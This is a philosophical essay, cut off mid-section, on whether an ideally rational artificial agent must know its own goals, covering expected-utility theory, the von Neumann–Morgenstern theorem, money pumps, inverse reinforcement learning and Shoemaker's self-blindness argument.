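# Whether ideal rationality entails that an artificial agent knows its own goals

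## What it would mean for rationality to guarantee knowledge of one's goals

An artificial agent is a machine or program that chooses actions to bring about certain states of the world. Theorists usually describe such an agent by its goal, which is roughly what it is trying to bring about, and by how well its choices serve that goal. An agent is ideally rational if its choices cannot be faulted given the information it has. A further question is whether such an agent must also know what its goal is, simply because it is rational.

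Work in decision theory and the philosophy of mind bears on whether an ideally rational agent must know its own goals. Decision theorists, who study choice under uncertainty mathematically, have worked out in detail what rational preferences look like. Philosophers of mind have argued about whether a rational thinker could fail to know its own beliefs. The two groups don't always mean the same thing by "rational", and they agree even less on what "goal" means.

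The question is whether an ideally rational artificial agent would know its own goals, and it can be asked even if no real AI system is or will be ideally rational. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines the argument that sophisticated systems will be hard to exploit and will therefore choose as expected-utility theory recommends, and concludes that the argument fails.

### Rational by which norms?

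Ideal rationality is perfect compliance with some set of norms, so whether it guarantees knowledge of one's goals depends on which norms are in the set. Barnett, in *Self-Knowledge Requirements and Moore's Paradox*, lists what philosophers have taken rationality to require, including logically consistent beliefs, probabilistically coherent degrees of belief, intending the necessary means to one's ends, and preferences that fit a utility function. If we add "know your own goals" to the list, then ideally rational agents know their goals by definition, which is uninformative. *What Do You Really Want?*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, uses the name *homo philosophicus* for a creature of roughly this kind. Its reasons alone fix its beliefs and desires, so it can know them by reflecting on its reasons, but only because it is stipulated to be that way.

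The versions worth arguing about start from norms that don't mention self-knowledge. Three are in common use.

**Coherence.** An agent is coherent if its preferences and degrees of belief satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory and probability. One axiom rules out cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The axioms do not specify what A, B and C should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* therefore describes the subject as a "minimal account of rationality" that leaves aside which values are appropriate.

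**Expected-utility choice.** Here the agent has a utility function $u$, a numerical scale of outcomes, and a probability function $P$ over the possible states of the world $S_1, \dots, S_n$. It picks the act $A$ with the highest value of

$$EU(A) = \sum_{i} P(S_i)\, u(A(S_i)),$$

where $A(S_i)$ is the outcome of doing $A$ in state $S_i$. The statistician Leonard Savage's example was a cook deciding whether to break a sixth egg, possibly rotten, into an omelette. Suppose the six-egg omelette has utility 6, the five-egg omelette 5 and a ruined one 0. Then the cook should break the egg only if the probability that it is good exceeds 5/6.

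These can look like the same norm twice. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, explains why they aren't. "Maximise expected utility" might mean "choose so that there is *some* utility function whose expectation you maximise", and that reading is equivalent to obeying the axioms. Or it might mean "given the utility function you have, maximise *its* expectation", and that reading is not. Imagine a machine that stores a utility function $u$ for paperclips, with a sign error in the routine that compares acts, so that it always picks the act with the lowest expected $u$. Its preferences are perfectly coherent, because they maximise the expectation of $-u$. Judged by the function it stores, it could hardly do worse. (Someone who thinks utilities are only a convenient way of summarising preferences, a view Buchak labels formalism, will deny that the machine has made a mistake at all. On that view $-u$ is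 simply its utility function.)

An agent is **reflectively stable** if, on examining its own goals and decision procedure, it would choose to keep them. The Alignment Forum's entry on *reflective stability* tests this by what the agent would build if it could design a successor or rewrite its own code. An agent that cares only about paperclips tries to build only other agents that care only about paperclips, so its goal is stable. A satisficer, which accepts any act whose expected results are good enough, is not reflectively stable. It would approve another satisficer as its successor, but it might also approve a maximiser, since it would expect good enough results from that too. According to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), an agent reliably preserves its goal only if it foresees the effects of self-modification and judges the future by its current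 utility function. It is disputed whether judging by a utility function involves knowing that function.

### Which goal? The case of a chess program

A simple chess program is useful here because its designer wrote down everything that goes into its choices. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that calculating every line of play from the opening position would involve about $10^{120}$ variations. Since no machine could do that, he proposed an approximate score for positions:

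$$f = 200\,\Delta_{\text{king}} + 9\,\Delta_{\text{queen}} + 5\,\Delta_{\text{rook}} + 3\,(\Delta_{\text{bishop}} + \Delta_{\text{knight}}) + \Delta_{\text{pawn}} - 0.5\,\Delta_{\text{weak}} + 0.1\,\Delta_{\text{moves}} + \dots$$

Each $\Delta$ is White's count of something minus Black's. Most count pieces, but $\Delta_{\text{weak}}$ counts doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, and $\Delta_{\text{moves}}$ counts legal moves. In the simplest version, the machine plays White. It lists its legal moves, lists Black's replies to each, and scores the resulting positions. It assumes that Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, and plays the move for which that lowest score is highest. In Shannon's illustration, three moves have lowest scores of +1, −7 and −6, and the machine plays the one with +1.

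There are at least three things one could mean by this program's goal.

A *utility function that fits its preferences* is any scale an observer could write down from which the program's choices follow. Shannon's $f$ is one. Doubling every coefficient in $f$ leaves the program's moves the same, so the doubled version fits just as well.

The *operative goal* is whatever in the agent steers its choices, whether or not the agent has any belief about it. In Shannon's design that is a high value of $f$ a few moves ahead, which is not strictly the same as winning, the goal Shannon himself had. Checkmate enters the formula only because he gave the king a value of 200, larger than all the other terms together, and he says it is there "artificially". He also says that the chess principles behind the other terms have only a statistical validity, so some positions will score high without being good.

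The *avowed goal* is the goal the agent reports pursuing. Shannon's machine makes no such report, but a programmer could make it print "I am trying to control the centre" before each move without changing its moves.

The utility function that best describes an agent may also fail to correspond to anything inside it. Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, discusses Daniel Dennett's anecdote about a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was a good description, since one could usually count on chasing that queen around the board, yet nothing in the program had that content. In one of several ways Cummins suggests this could happen, the program has poor tactics for seizing the centre, and good opponents respond in ways that leave the queen as the only piece able to protect the knights. The early queen moves then result from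 both the program's tactics and the opponents' play, and Cummins remarks that if anyone has the goal of drawing the queen out, it is the opponent.

In the minimal sense of "goal" that Dung gives in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps to predict, understand or control its behaviour. The rival program arguably has the goal of bringing out its queen in this sense. Dung contrasts this with a more demanding kind of goal-directedness, where the system represents how valuable different outcomes are and how its actions lead to them, and calculates what to do from both. It is hard to see how bringing out the queen could be the program's goal in the demanding sense, because the program assigns no value to it.

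### Using a goal without believing anything about it

If all other terms are equal, Shannon's program will give up its queen for two rooks, because the rooks score 10 and the queen scores 9. The program acts on this preference but doesn't seem to believe that it has it, because nothing it stores is about itself or what it is trying to do. It stores 64 numbers between −6 and +6 for the contents of the squares, a few more for whose move it is and the like, lists of available moves, and the scores of the positions under comparison. One routine computes $f$ and another compares the results.

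Cummins says that a system can execute a rule without representing it. He imagines a program that diagnoses faulty appliances. An expert just follows the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug", while a novice believes "if it isn't plugged in, it won't start" and has to reason from that belief to the action. Cummins thinks a belief must at least be represented in the system, be available as a premise in its reasoning, and be open to revision in light of evidence. The rules a program executes meet none of these conditions.

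The formula may well be written in a file on the computer's disk. But Cummins argues that the file is a representation for the interpreter, the separate piece of software that reads it and runs the chess program, and not for the chess program itself. Similarly, a person doesn't know their genome just because it is stored in a hospital database.

Someone who finds Cummins's conditions too strict may say that the rival program believes its queen should come out early, but that does not attribute self-knowledge to it. The designer credited the program with a belief about chess, not with a belief about itself such as "I am trying to get my queen out early."

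Decision theorists make a related point about people. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry, also titled *Decision Theory*, someone can satisfy expected-utility theory without seeing herself as maximising expected utility, or even having the concept. She can therefore follow the theory without knowing that she does, but this doesn't show that she could be ignorant of her goals. A person who had never heard of expected utility could still know that she wants money.

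### What would count as knowing it

An agent might know its goal under a description without knowing the content. Take an agent that has one instruction, "do whatever my designer wants", and no idea what the designer wants. Asked for its goal, it has a true answer. It could not say whether making paperclips would count as success. Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, proposes a design that makes this gap permanent, or is meant to. Part of the agent's utility function sits inside a sealed component, which returns a score for any state the agent considers but which the agent can't inspect. A further term lowers the agent's total as it learns more about what is inside. Such an agent could know that it seeks whatever the sealed component scores highly, and know little else about it. (The design is untested, and Garcia doubted that anyone could yet run a meaningful experiment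 on it.)

Knowing something is also different from being able to find it out. In another of Cummins's examples, he gives a driver directions to his house that mention only left turns, right turns, and numbers of intersections and houses, and a second set of directions to his friend Paul's house. The driver could follow both without error, but she couldn't tell whether Cummins and Paul live in the same place unless she drove both routes or traced them on a good map. Before she does either, she could find out where the house is but doesn't yet know. An agent with a record of its own choices might be in the same position with respect to its goal. It need not find out by introspection, either. A self-blind thinker, as the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker uses the term, would be fully rational but unable to learn its own mental states by introspection, and it might still learn them by watching what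 it does.

Finally, a defender of the guarantee may want to claim less than knowledge. Barnett distinguishes three requirements about belief, which one can restate for goals. If an agent is pursuing G, rationality might require that it *know* that it is pursuing G, or only that it *believe* it is, or only that it *not believe that it isn't*. Shannon's program and a rock both meet the weakest requirement, because neither has any beliefs about goals and so neither has false ones.

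### How strong is "guarantee"?

Someone who says that ideal rationality entails knowledge of one's goals could have any of these claims in mind.

- *Knowing one's goal is part of being rational.* A single possible agent that satisfies all the norms and doesn't know its goal would refute this.
- *Rationality gives an agent a reason to find out its goal.* A rational agent that stood to gain nothing by finding out, judged by its own goal, would refute this.
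- *Rational agents tend to know their goals.* Isolated counterexamples would leave this standing, and what would refute it is evidence that, among the agents in question, the more rational ones know their goals no more often than the rest.

Only the claim that knowledge is part of being rational is an entailment in the logician's sense. Its strongest form goes like this:

> For every possible agent, if it perfectly follows a set of norms N, none of which mentions self-knowledge, and its operative goal is G, then it knows that it is pursuing G, under a description that gives the content of G.

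An agent is *goal-opaque* if its operative goal guides its choices but it doesn't know that goal. So the strong claim is that no agent that satisfies N is goal-opaque. Shannon's program is goal-opaque, but it doesn't refute the claim, because it is far from ideal. It ranks positions by a number, so its ranking contains no cycles, but it has no degrees of belief and searches only a few moves ahead.

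Combining three senses of rationality, three of goal and three of guarantee gives twenty-seven claims, and there is no reason to expect them all to have the same truth value. If "goal" means the avowed goal, an agent that sincerely reports a goal presumably believes that it has that goal, so the doubt is mainly about whether the belief is true. If "goal" instead means the utility function that fits the agent's preferences, and formalism about utility is right, there is nothing to know beyond the preferences themselves. The claim then becomes that coherent agents know what they prefer.

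The choice of norms matters in the same way. Reflective stability, as defined above, involves an agent examining its own goals, so it seems to presuppose that the agent represents them in some way, whereas the axioms of coherence involve no such examination. The definition of "agent" can also affect the answer. Dung suggests that acting for reasons, in the fullest sense, may require the ability to represent one's reasons *as* reasons and to endorse or reject them. If only systems with that ability count as agents, then every agent can reflect on much of what motivates it, whether or not it is rational.

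## What coherent preferences show about an agent's utility function

Every agent with coherent preferences has a utility function, by a theorem from von Neumann and Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). The axioms of coherence involve no self-examination, but because the theorem connects them with utility functions, one might hope to show that every such agent also knows its utility function.

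### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A robot that stocks the drinks trolley in an office might prefer serving coffee to serving tea, and tea to milk. The theorem concerns its preferences among *lotteries*. A lottery gives each outcome with some known probability, such as a 30% chance of coffee and a 70% chance of milk. Tea for certain also counts as a lottery. The usual modern version of the theorem has four axioms.

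- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the robot prefers one of them or is indifferent. It may not leave a pair unranked.
- *Transitivity.* If it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N. This rules out cycles.
- *Continuity.* If it prefers L to M and M to N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to it as M. This rules out a horror of milk so great that the robot would settle for tea rather than gamble on coffee with any risk of milk, however small.
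- *Independence.* If it prefers L to M, it still does when one mixes each of them with the same chance of the same third lottery. A robot that prefers coffee to tea may not prefer a coin flip between tea and milk to a coin flip between coffee and milk.

(Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own list divides things up differently, and none of their axioms has the name "independence".)

If the robot's preferences satisfy these axioms, then there is a function $u$ that gives each outcome $x_i$ a number, such that for any two lotteries

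$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_i L(x_i)\,u(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i M(x_i)\,u(x_i).$$

Here $L(x_i)$ is the probability of $x_i$ in lottery $L$, and $L \succsim M$ means that the robot either prefers $L$ to $M$ or is indifferent between them.

To construct $u$, we assign 1 to the best outcome, coffee, and 0 to the worst, milk. By continuity, the robot finds tea exactly as good as some lottery between coffee and milk. If that lottery has a 70% chance of coffee, then $u(\text{tea}) = 0.7$. By independence, we can substitute it for tea wherever tea appears in another lottery. So a lottery with a 30% chance of coffee, 20% of tea and 50% of milk is as good as a $0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 44\%$ chance of coffee, with milk otherwise. A coin flip between tea and milk is as good as a 35% chance of coffee, so the robot must prefer the first lottery. Every lottery reduces in this way to a chance of coffee, which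 is its expected utility.

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 5, coffee gets 15, tea 12 and milk 5, and no preference changes. In general, replacing $u$ by $au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$ (a positive affine transformation) preserves the preferences, and no other change does. Squaring the original numbers, for instance, keeps the drinks in the same order but gives tea 0.49, so the robot would prefer a 60% chance of coffee to tea. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compare utility with energy in mechanics, which has no natural zero or unit either. So this robot's utility function shows only that tea lies 70% of the way from milk to coffee. It doesn't show whether the robot thinks milk is bad or just less good.

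Von Neumann and Morgenstern had some doubts about completeness, because it might be more realistic for someone neither to prefer one of two options nor to find them equally desirable. Without completeness, they thought, the theory would give something like a list of several numbers for each outcome. An agent with incomplete preferences would have no single utility function to know.

### The money pump

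Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends each axiom as a requirement of rationality by describing how an agent that violates it could lose money for nothing. Suppose the robot prefers coffee to tea, tea to milk, and milk to coffee. It has a crate of coffee and a budget of \$100. A supplier offers to swap the coffee for milk, then the milk for tea, and the robot agrees both times. The supplier then offers to swap the tea for coffee at a price of \$1, and the robot pays. It now has its original crate and \$99, and after a hundred such rounds it will have the crate and no money.

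*Money-Pump Arguments* presents the case for completeness, transitivity and independence as compelling, and the case for continuity as weaker. Cyclic preferences would be a problem even without the supplier. If someone offered the robot all three crates, it would prefer another to whichever one it took.

A robot whose preferences don't form this cycle is safe from this money pump, even if it doesn't understand why. If it prefers coffee to milk, it turns down the first swap.

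Self-knowledge enters the argument when the agent can look ahead. A cyclic agent that foresaw where the whole series of offers led might refuse the first swap. According to the forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, Gustafsson therefore constructs further pumps that work on agents with foresight. These pumps rely on decision-tree separability, roughly the assumption that what it is rational to do at a given point depends only on what the agent can still bring about from there. To look ahead, an agent has to predict what it will choose later, so it must already have beliefs about its own preferences. But the agent's foresight is an assumption of these pumps and doesn't follow from coherence, since an agent without foresight can be coherent.

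### The function exists, whether or not the agent believes in it

By the theorem, if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, then there is a function $u$ that represents them. It doesn't follow that the agent knows that $u$ represents them, because the axioms are conditions on a ranking of lotteries and place no restriction on what the agent believes about that ranking.

For example, the robot's program could multiply the chance of each drink by 1, 0.7 or 0, add up the results and pick the lottery with the highest total. Its preferences would then satisfy all four axioms. A second program could answer questions about the robot, reasoning from the premise that the robot is trying to serve as much milk as possible. Changing that premise to coffee, or deleting the second program, would not change how the robot ranks lotteries. The robot is therefore equally coherent whether the premise is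 false, true or absent.

Coherence also covers degrees of belief, which must obey the probability axioms, but this doesn't help much. If the robot is 80% confident that it prefers milk to coffee, the axioms require it to be 20% confident that it doesn't. They don't require it to be right. (An agent could even spread its confidence coherently over many possible utility functions of its own.)

Von Neumann and Morgenstern write as if people know their preferences. They expect the individual to have "a clear intuition" of preference and to be able to tell which of two events he prefers. This is part of their informal picture; the axioms contain only the relation of preference and the operation of mixing two options. Even in the informal picture, people don't know their utility functions. Von Neumann and Morgenstern grant that an ordinary person "does not measure his utilities exactly", and compare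 this with how people get by without measuring light or heat.

### Is there anything behind the preferences?

To know its utility function, the robot would have to know different things depending on what a utility function is. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts two readings. On the mentalistic reading, utilities and degrees of belief are psychologically real. On the behaviouristic reading, which is close to the formalism described earlier, they merely represent the agent's preferences. Okasha says that philosophers typically adopt the mentalistic reading and economists the behaviouristic one.

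Von Neumann and Morgenstern come close to the behaviouristic reading when they say they have "practically defined" numerical utility as the thing for which it is legitimate to calculate expectations. A stronger reading also removes any difference between preference and choice. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, describes an interpretation of this kind, on which utility is a measure of preference and choice reveals preference.

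If that is right, then for the robot, knowing its utility function is the same as knowing how it would choose, and there isn't much to learn. With the best outcome fixed at 1 and the worst at 0, only $n - 2$ further numbers are needed to determine an agent's preferences among the infinitely many lotteries over $n$ outcomes, and the robot's case requires just one. Still, the robot could know the answer to every particular question about what it prefers without ever having worked out that number, just as fluent speakers can usually tell whether a sentence is grammatical though few could write down the grammar.

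The mentalistic reading sets a higher standard. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a 2026 draft paper mainly about probabilities, describes the disagreement as one about what explains what. Constructivists take preferences as fundamental and treat probabilities as a way of describing patterns in them. Realists hold that agents have degrees of belief which help to *cause* their preferences. A realist about utilities can likewise hold that an agent's utilities help to cause its preferences. This needn't mean that the agent has numbers in its head or does any arithmetic. According to the paper, multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding the results is only one way an agent's preferences could come to maximise expected utility.

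For a realist, an agent that knows its utility function knows a cause of its preferences, and it could know all of its preferences but be wrong about that cause. If the paperclip machine with the sign error looked only at its own choices, it would conclude that it hates paperclips. A realist might say that it had missed the utility function it stores.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues that even people who want to explain choices by beliefs and desires should interpret *preferences* behaviourally. They would then infer the beliefs and desires from the pattern of preferences. An agent that knew itself only through such inference would be in much the same position as an outside observer.

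Okasha concludes that the mentalistic reading is better for describing agents, but that the behaviouristic reading is still needed for normative purposes. Since ideal rationality is a matter of norms, this suggests taking the behaviouristic reading seriously, and on that reading there is less for an agent to know. Self-knowledge is then easier to achieve, but it still doesn't follow from coherence, because the axioms don't require an agent to know its preferences either.

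### Working it out from one's own choices

The best reply is that a coherent agent can use a mechanical procedure to work out its utility function from its preferences, even if it doesn't know the function at first. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more about a utility function than just its ranking of outcomes.

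The procedure is known as the *standard gamble*. The robot sets coffee at 1 and milk at 0. It then asks itself whether it would take tea for certain or a gamble that gives coffee with probability $p$ and milk otherwise. If $p$ is 50%, it would take the tea, and if $p$ is 90%, it would take the gamble. It would still take the tea at 60% and the gamble at 80%. At 70% it is indifferent, so the two options have the same expected utility:

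$$u(\text{tea}) = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7.$$

This is the number we used to construct the utility function, so nothing about the function remains to be found. If the robot halves the remaining range each time, it needs only ten questions to find the utility of tea to within a thousandth. An agent that cared about fifty outcomes, and knew which were the best and the worst, would need 480 questions, ten for each of the other 48.

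If the procedure works, the robot can say what it values and how much, which is far more substantial self-knowledge than "I pursue whatever my utility function favours". But it has to run the procedure first, and coherence gives it no reason to. If it does run the procedure, the harder problem is whether it can trust the answers.

#### Predicting one's own choices

Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought that an investigator should be able to learn someone's preferences "by mere 'questioning'". When the robot questions itself, its answers are predictions about what it would do, and coherence doesn't make those predictions accurate. Suppose it would take tea over a 60% chance of coffee, but predicts that it would accept any chance of coffee above 55% instead. It will conclude that tea is worth 0.55. This mistake breaks none of the axioms, because the robot's actual choices are as coherent as before.

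The robot might do better to feed the imaginary gamble into the routine that makes its real choices and see what comes out. That seems like a good method if the robot has access to the routine and the routine treats imaginary gambles like real ones. But then the robot has a special source of information about itself that it didn't get from being coherent.

The robot could instead rely on choices it has made. A single choice gives only a bound. If the robot once took tea over a 60% chance of coffee, then tea is worth at least 0.6 to it. Choices don't reveal indifference, since an indifferent robot still has to choose something. To get from bounds to a number, the robot needs to face gambles close to the point where it is indifferent, keep the same preferences throughout, and remember what it chose.

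#### One pattern of behaviour, many reward functions

Most agents will not happen to face the right gambles. AI researchers know the resulting difficulty from *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes, and looks for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem is to find an agent's reward function from its policy.

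Too many reward functions fit any given behaviour. A reward function that is zero everywhere fits, because it makes all policies equally good. So does one that gives 1 for whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 for anything else. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) remark in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that one can always construct an objective for which a given policy is optimal.

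One could perhaps dismiss those reward functions as cheating. It is harder to dismiss the ones that come from *potential-based shaping*. Suppose that a reward counts for less the later it comes, by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step. Pick any bounded function $\Phi$ of the agent's situation, called a potential, and replace the reward $R$ for going from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ by action $a$ with

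$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

When the agent leaves a situation, it loses whatever it gained for entering it. When we add up the discounted rewards along a path, these terms all cancel except $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting point. This term is the same for every path from $s_0$, so the best policy doesn't change.

Suppose the robot goes from the kitchen through a corridor to the office, where it gets a reward of 10 and the trip ends. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the trip is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Now give the corridor a potential of 4 and the other two places 0. The robot earns $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$ for entering the corridor and $10 - 4 = 6$ for going on to the office, so the trip is still worth $3.6 + 0.9 \times 6 = 9$. If it turns back to the kitchen, it earns $3.6 - 0.9 \times 4 = 0$, as before. So a robot that gets a reward for entering the corridor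 will behave just like one that gets nothing until it reaches the office.

This is consistent with the claim that $u$ is unique up to positive affine transformation. That claim is about the utility of complete outcomes, in this case whole trips, and shaping adds the same constant to every trip from the same starting point. But shaping leaves open how the value of a trip divides among its parts, for example, whether the robot wants to be in the corridor or only wants to get through it. One would expect an agent that knew its goals to be able to say which.

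A bigger gap is that the theorem starts from preferences among *all* lotteries, while a policy only shows what the agent chooses in the situations it meets. If coffee is always available and the robot always serves it, tea's utility might be 0.7 or 0.1, and the robot could not tell which from its own behaviour.

#### Separating what one wants from what one believes

The gambles so far have had known probabilities. Real decisions seldom do, so the robot's choices usually depend on its degrees of belief as well as its utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern avoided this problem by treating probabilities as long-run frequencies. Savage later derived both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. His method assumes that an outcome has the same value whatever state of the world it occurs in.

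*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* shows what can happen without that assumption. Suppose the robot thinks that rain and sun are equally likely and doesn't care about the weather. Compare it with a second robot that gives rain a probability of only 1/4, but values every drink at twice the first robot's utility when it rains and at two thirds of it when the sun shines. Take a plan that leads to coffee if it rains and milk if it is sunny. Its expected utility is $\tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.5$ for the first robot and $\tfrac14 \times 2 = 0.5$ for the second. The two robots agree about every other plan too, because $\tfrac14 \times 2$ and $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac23$ both equal $\tfrac12$. So even a complete record of its choices among such plans wouldn't tell a robot whether it expects a lot of rain or cares a lot about what happens when it rains. (A constructivist will reply that there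 is no difference between the two robots to be ignorant of. The paper defends a form of realism on which there is.)

The problem remains even if the robot sticks to dice and other devices with known chances. The standard gamble gives tea a utility of 0.7 only if the robot is 70% confident of winning. If it suspects that someone has rigged the device and is only 50% confident, the same indifference means that tea is worth 0.5 to it. So the robot can work out its utilities from its choices only if it knows what it believes about the device. A well-known argument in the philosophy of mind aims to show that a rational agent couldn't fail to know such beliefs.

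## The argument that a rational agent cannot be ignorant of its own beliefs

The argument comes from Sydney Shoemaker, who held in papers spanning several decades that self-blindness is impossible. A self-blind person would be fully rational and understand what belief is, but could learn what they believe only the way other people could learn it.

Shoemaker modelled self-blindness on colour-blindness. A self-blind person can find out that they expect rain by noticing that they have packed an umbrella, just as a colour-blind person can find out that a tomato is red by asking someone. Parrott (2017), in *Self-Blindness and Self-Knowledge*, stresses that the inability to know one's beliefs without such evidence has to be total. Most people have a few beliefs they could discover only by watching themselves, and that doesn't make them self-blind.

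### Moore's paradox

The argument starts from the philosopher G. E. Moore's observation that it would be absurd for him to say "I went to the pictures last Tuesday but I don't believe that I did". Yet the sentence isn't a contradiction, because he could have gone and then forgotten. Somebody else could also say the same about Moore without absurdity. Moore's paradox is the problem of explaining why it is absurd when he says it himself.

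Smithies, in *Belief and Self-Knowledge*, separates two forms of such sentences. The omissive form is "p, but I don't believe that p", and the commissive form is "I believe that p, but it's not the case that p". Someone with a long record of car accidents might know that he is a bad driver and also know that he can't stop believing he is a good one. His thought "I believe I'm a good driver, but I'm not" could then be true and even rational, although he has contradictory beliefs and so isn't fully rational. A belief of the omissive form, however, can't be true, because believing the first half makes the second half false. Shoemaker's argument uses the omissive form, and "Moorean" will refer to that form from here on.

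### George

Shoemaker asks us to imagine a self-blind man called George. The argument then goes like this.

1. George's evidence about the weather could show that it is raining while the evidence about his own behaviour suggests that he doesn't believe it. He would then seem to have good grounds for saying "It's raining, but I don't believe that it's raining".
2. Any rational person can see that this is an improper thing to say. George is rational, so he won't say it.
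3. George also understands what belief is. If someone asks whether he believes that it's raining, he will see that he ought to answer "yes" just in case he would answer "yes" to "Is it raining?" He can also use "I believe" to soften a claim, like someone who has lost their keys and says "I believe they're in my office" on the strength of a hunch.
4. So George will say and do what a person with ordinary self-knowledge would say and do.
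5. If self-blindness were a real possibility, there should be something that would at least provide good evidence that a person had it. There is nothing, so it isn't a real possibility.

Step 5 looks like behaviourism, the view that there is nothing more to having a mind than behaving in certain ways. Anyone who rejects behaviourism will say that two people can behave alike and still differ mentally. Shoemaker had an answer to this, which Barnett reports. People do know their own minds, and this ability must have evolved. If a creature without it would behave in exactly the same way, then it gave our ancestors no advantage, and it is bizarre that evolution should have gone to the trouble. Barnett finds this far from decisive but agrees that a faculty with no effect on behaviour would be "mildly fishy". (Evolution does produce useless by-products, such as the redness of blood, so it is perhaps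 not very fishy.)

Parrott defends the step differently. He reads Shoemaker as arguing from George's ability to reason, not from his outward behaviour. George can reason from what he takes to be true to whatever actions are appropriate given that truth, and in many situations one of those actions is to say what he believes. If he can do that just by being rational, it is hard to see in what sense he is blind to his own beliefs.

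### Introspection as inner perception

Shoemaker argued against the theory that we know our own minds by a kind of inner perception. *A guide to Shoemaker’s ‘Self-knowledge and inner sense’* (2004) explains why this theory is attractive. It is a contingent fact that you believe it's raining, since you might not have believed it, and perception is the standard way of learning contingent facts.

In its most literal version, the theory treats a belief as an object which one perceives inwardly, much as one sees a glass on a table. Shoemaker thought that this version fails for several reasons. For instance, you can look at a person and take them for someone else, but it doesn't seem possible to pick out your belief that it's raining and take it for a belief that it's Tuesday. He then turned to a weaker version, which he called the *broad perceptual model*. It makes only two claims:

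- *The causal condition.* Our mental states cause our beliefs about them.
- *The independence condition.* Those mental states exist independently of our knowing about them in this way, and even of our having any mechanism for knowing about them.

Trees would exist even if no creature could see them. Similarly, if the independence condition is true, a creature could be self-blind, meaning that it has beliefs and can think about beliefs but lacks the mechanism that detects its own. So if self-blindness is impossible, the independence condition is false, and so is the broad perceptual model.

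This matters for artificial agents because engineers would naturally think of self-knowledge as inner perception. On that view, an agent knows what it believes if it has a component that reads its states and reports on them, and its designers could leave that component out. If Shoemaker is right, they couldn't leave it out and still have an agent that was fully rational and understood what beliefs are.

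A *constitutive* theory would replace inner perception. On such a theory, a belief and the knowledge of it are not wholly separate. The philosopher Matthew Boyle holds that believing something and believing that you believe it are the same state under two descriptions. Shoemaker himself held that the belief that you believe p has the belief that p as an essential part.

Parrott grants that self-blindness is impossible but denies that this supports a constitutive theory. Two properties can be distinct even if things of a certain kind can't have the first without the second. For example, being greater than ten is distinct from being odd, since 12 has only the first property and 3 has only the second, but a prime number greater than ten must be odd because of what it is to be prime. Similarly, a belief could be distinct from the ability to know about it, and the nature of rationality could be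 what prevents a rational thinker from having the belief without the ability.

He explains why rationality would do this as follows. Suppose I find out that I believe my neighbourhood is unsafe by noticing that I keep checking the locks and glancing over my shoulder. This is good evidence that I have the belief, but it is no evidence that the neighbourhood is unsafe, and it leaves open whether I have any reason for the belief. If I always learned about my beliefs in this way, they would seem to me like facts about a stranger, which my judgement might or might not affect. But a rational thinker who ascribes a belief to herself takes it to depend on her reasons, and her judgement about those reasons changes it immediately. So she must normally have some other way of knowing it.

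It isn't clear that this works. George would presumably stop believing in the rain as soon as he saw a clear sky, whether or not he knew that he had believed in it. The immediate connection between reasons and beliefs seems to hold at the level of the beliefs themselves, and might not require any special access to them. Parrott's argument also covers only thinkers that can ascribe beliefs to themselves, and an agent can be coherent without that ability. If the argument succeeds, it shows that these thinkers have a standing *disposition* to form true beliefs about their own beliefs, which distraction or fatigue can block. Parrott counts this as an advantage, since it explains why people are sometimes wrong about what they believe.

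### How a self-blind person could know what to say

Kind (2003), in *Shoemaker, Self-Blindness and Moore's Paradox*, argues that Shoemaker conflates introspective awareness with self-knowledge. George lacks introspective awareness by definition, but he may still have plenty of self-knowledge, because he has access to third-person evidence about his beliefs. Kind claims that Shoemaker ignores some of this evidence, and that it can explain George's sensible remarks about Moore's paradox. If so, those remarks don't show that George has introspection after all, and Shoemaker's argument doesn't refute the view that introspection is a kind of inner perception.

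This reply allows that George often knows what he believes, because he has evidence about himself. But a rational agent can always lack evidence or have misleading evidence, so on this view rationality does not guarantee that an agent knows its own beliefs.

Barnett works out what George would do when his evidence about himself is misleading, and concludes that step 4 of the argument is false. In one case George takes a true-or-false exam in permanent marker, where he can either mark a statement as true or leave it blank. The first statement is that George doesn't currently believe it will rain. He does believe it, because the meteorological evidence is strong, but his behaviour, including leaving his umbrella at home, suggests that he doesn't. Going by his behaviour, he marks the statement as true. Later he comes to "It will rain" and marks that as true too. A person who could introspect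 would have left the first statement blank.

Shoemaker thought George would see the need to coordinate such answers. Barnett agrees that George will try. But since George is wrong about what he believes, he will think he is coordinating them when he isn't.

#### Why George still avoids the Moorean sentence

Barnett explains why George doesn't say "It will rain, but I don't believe it", even if he can be so wrong about himself. The explanation doesn't assume that George has any introspective knowledge.

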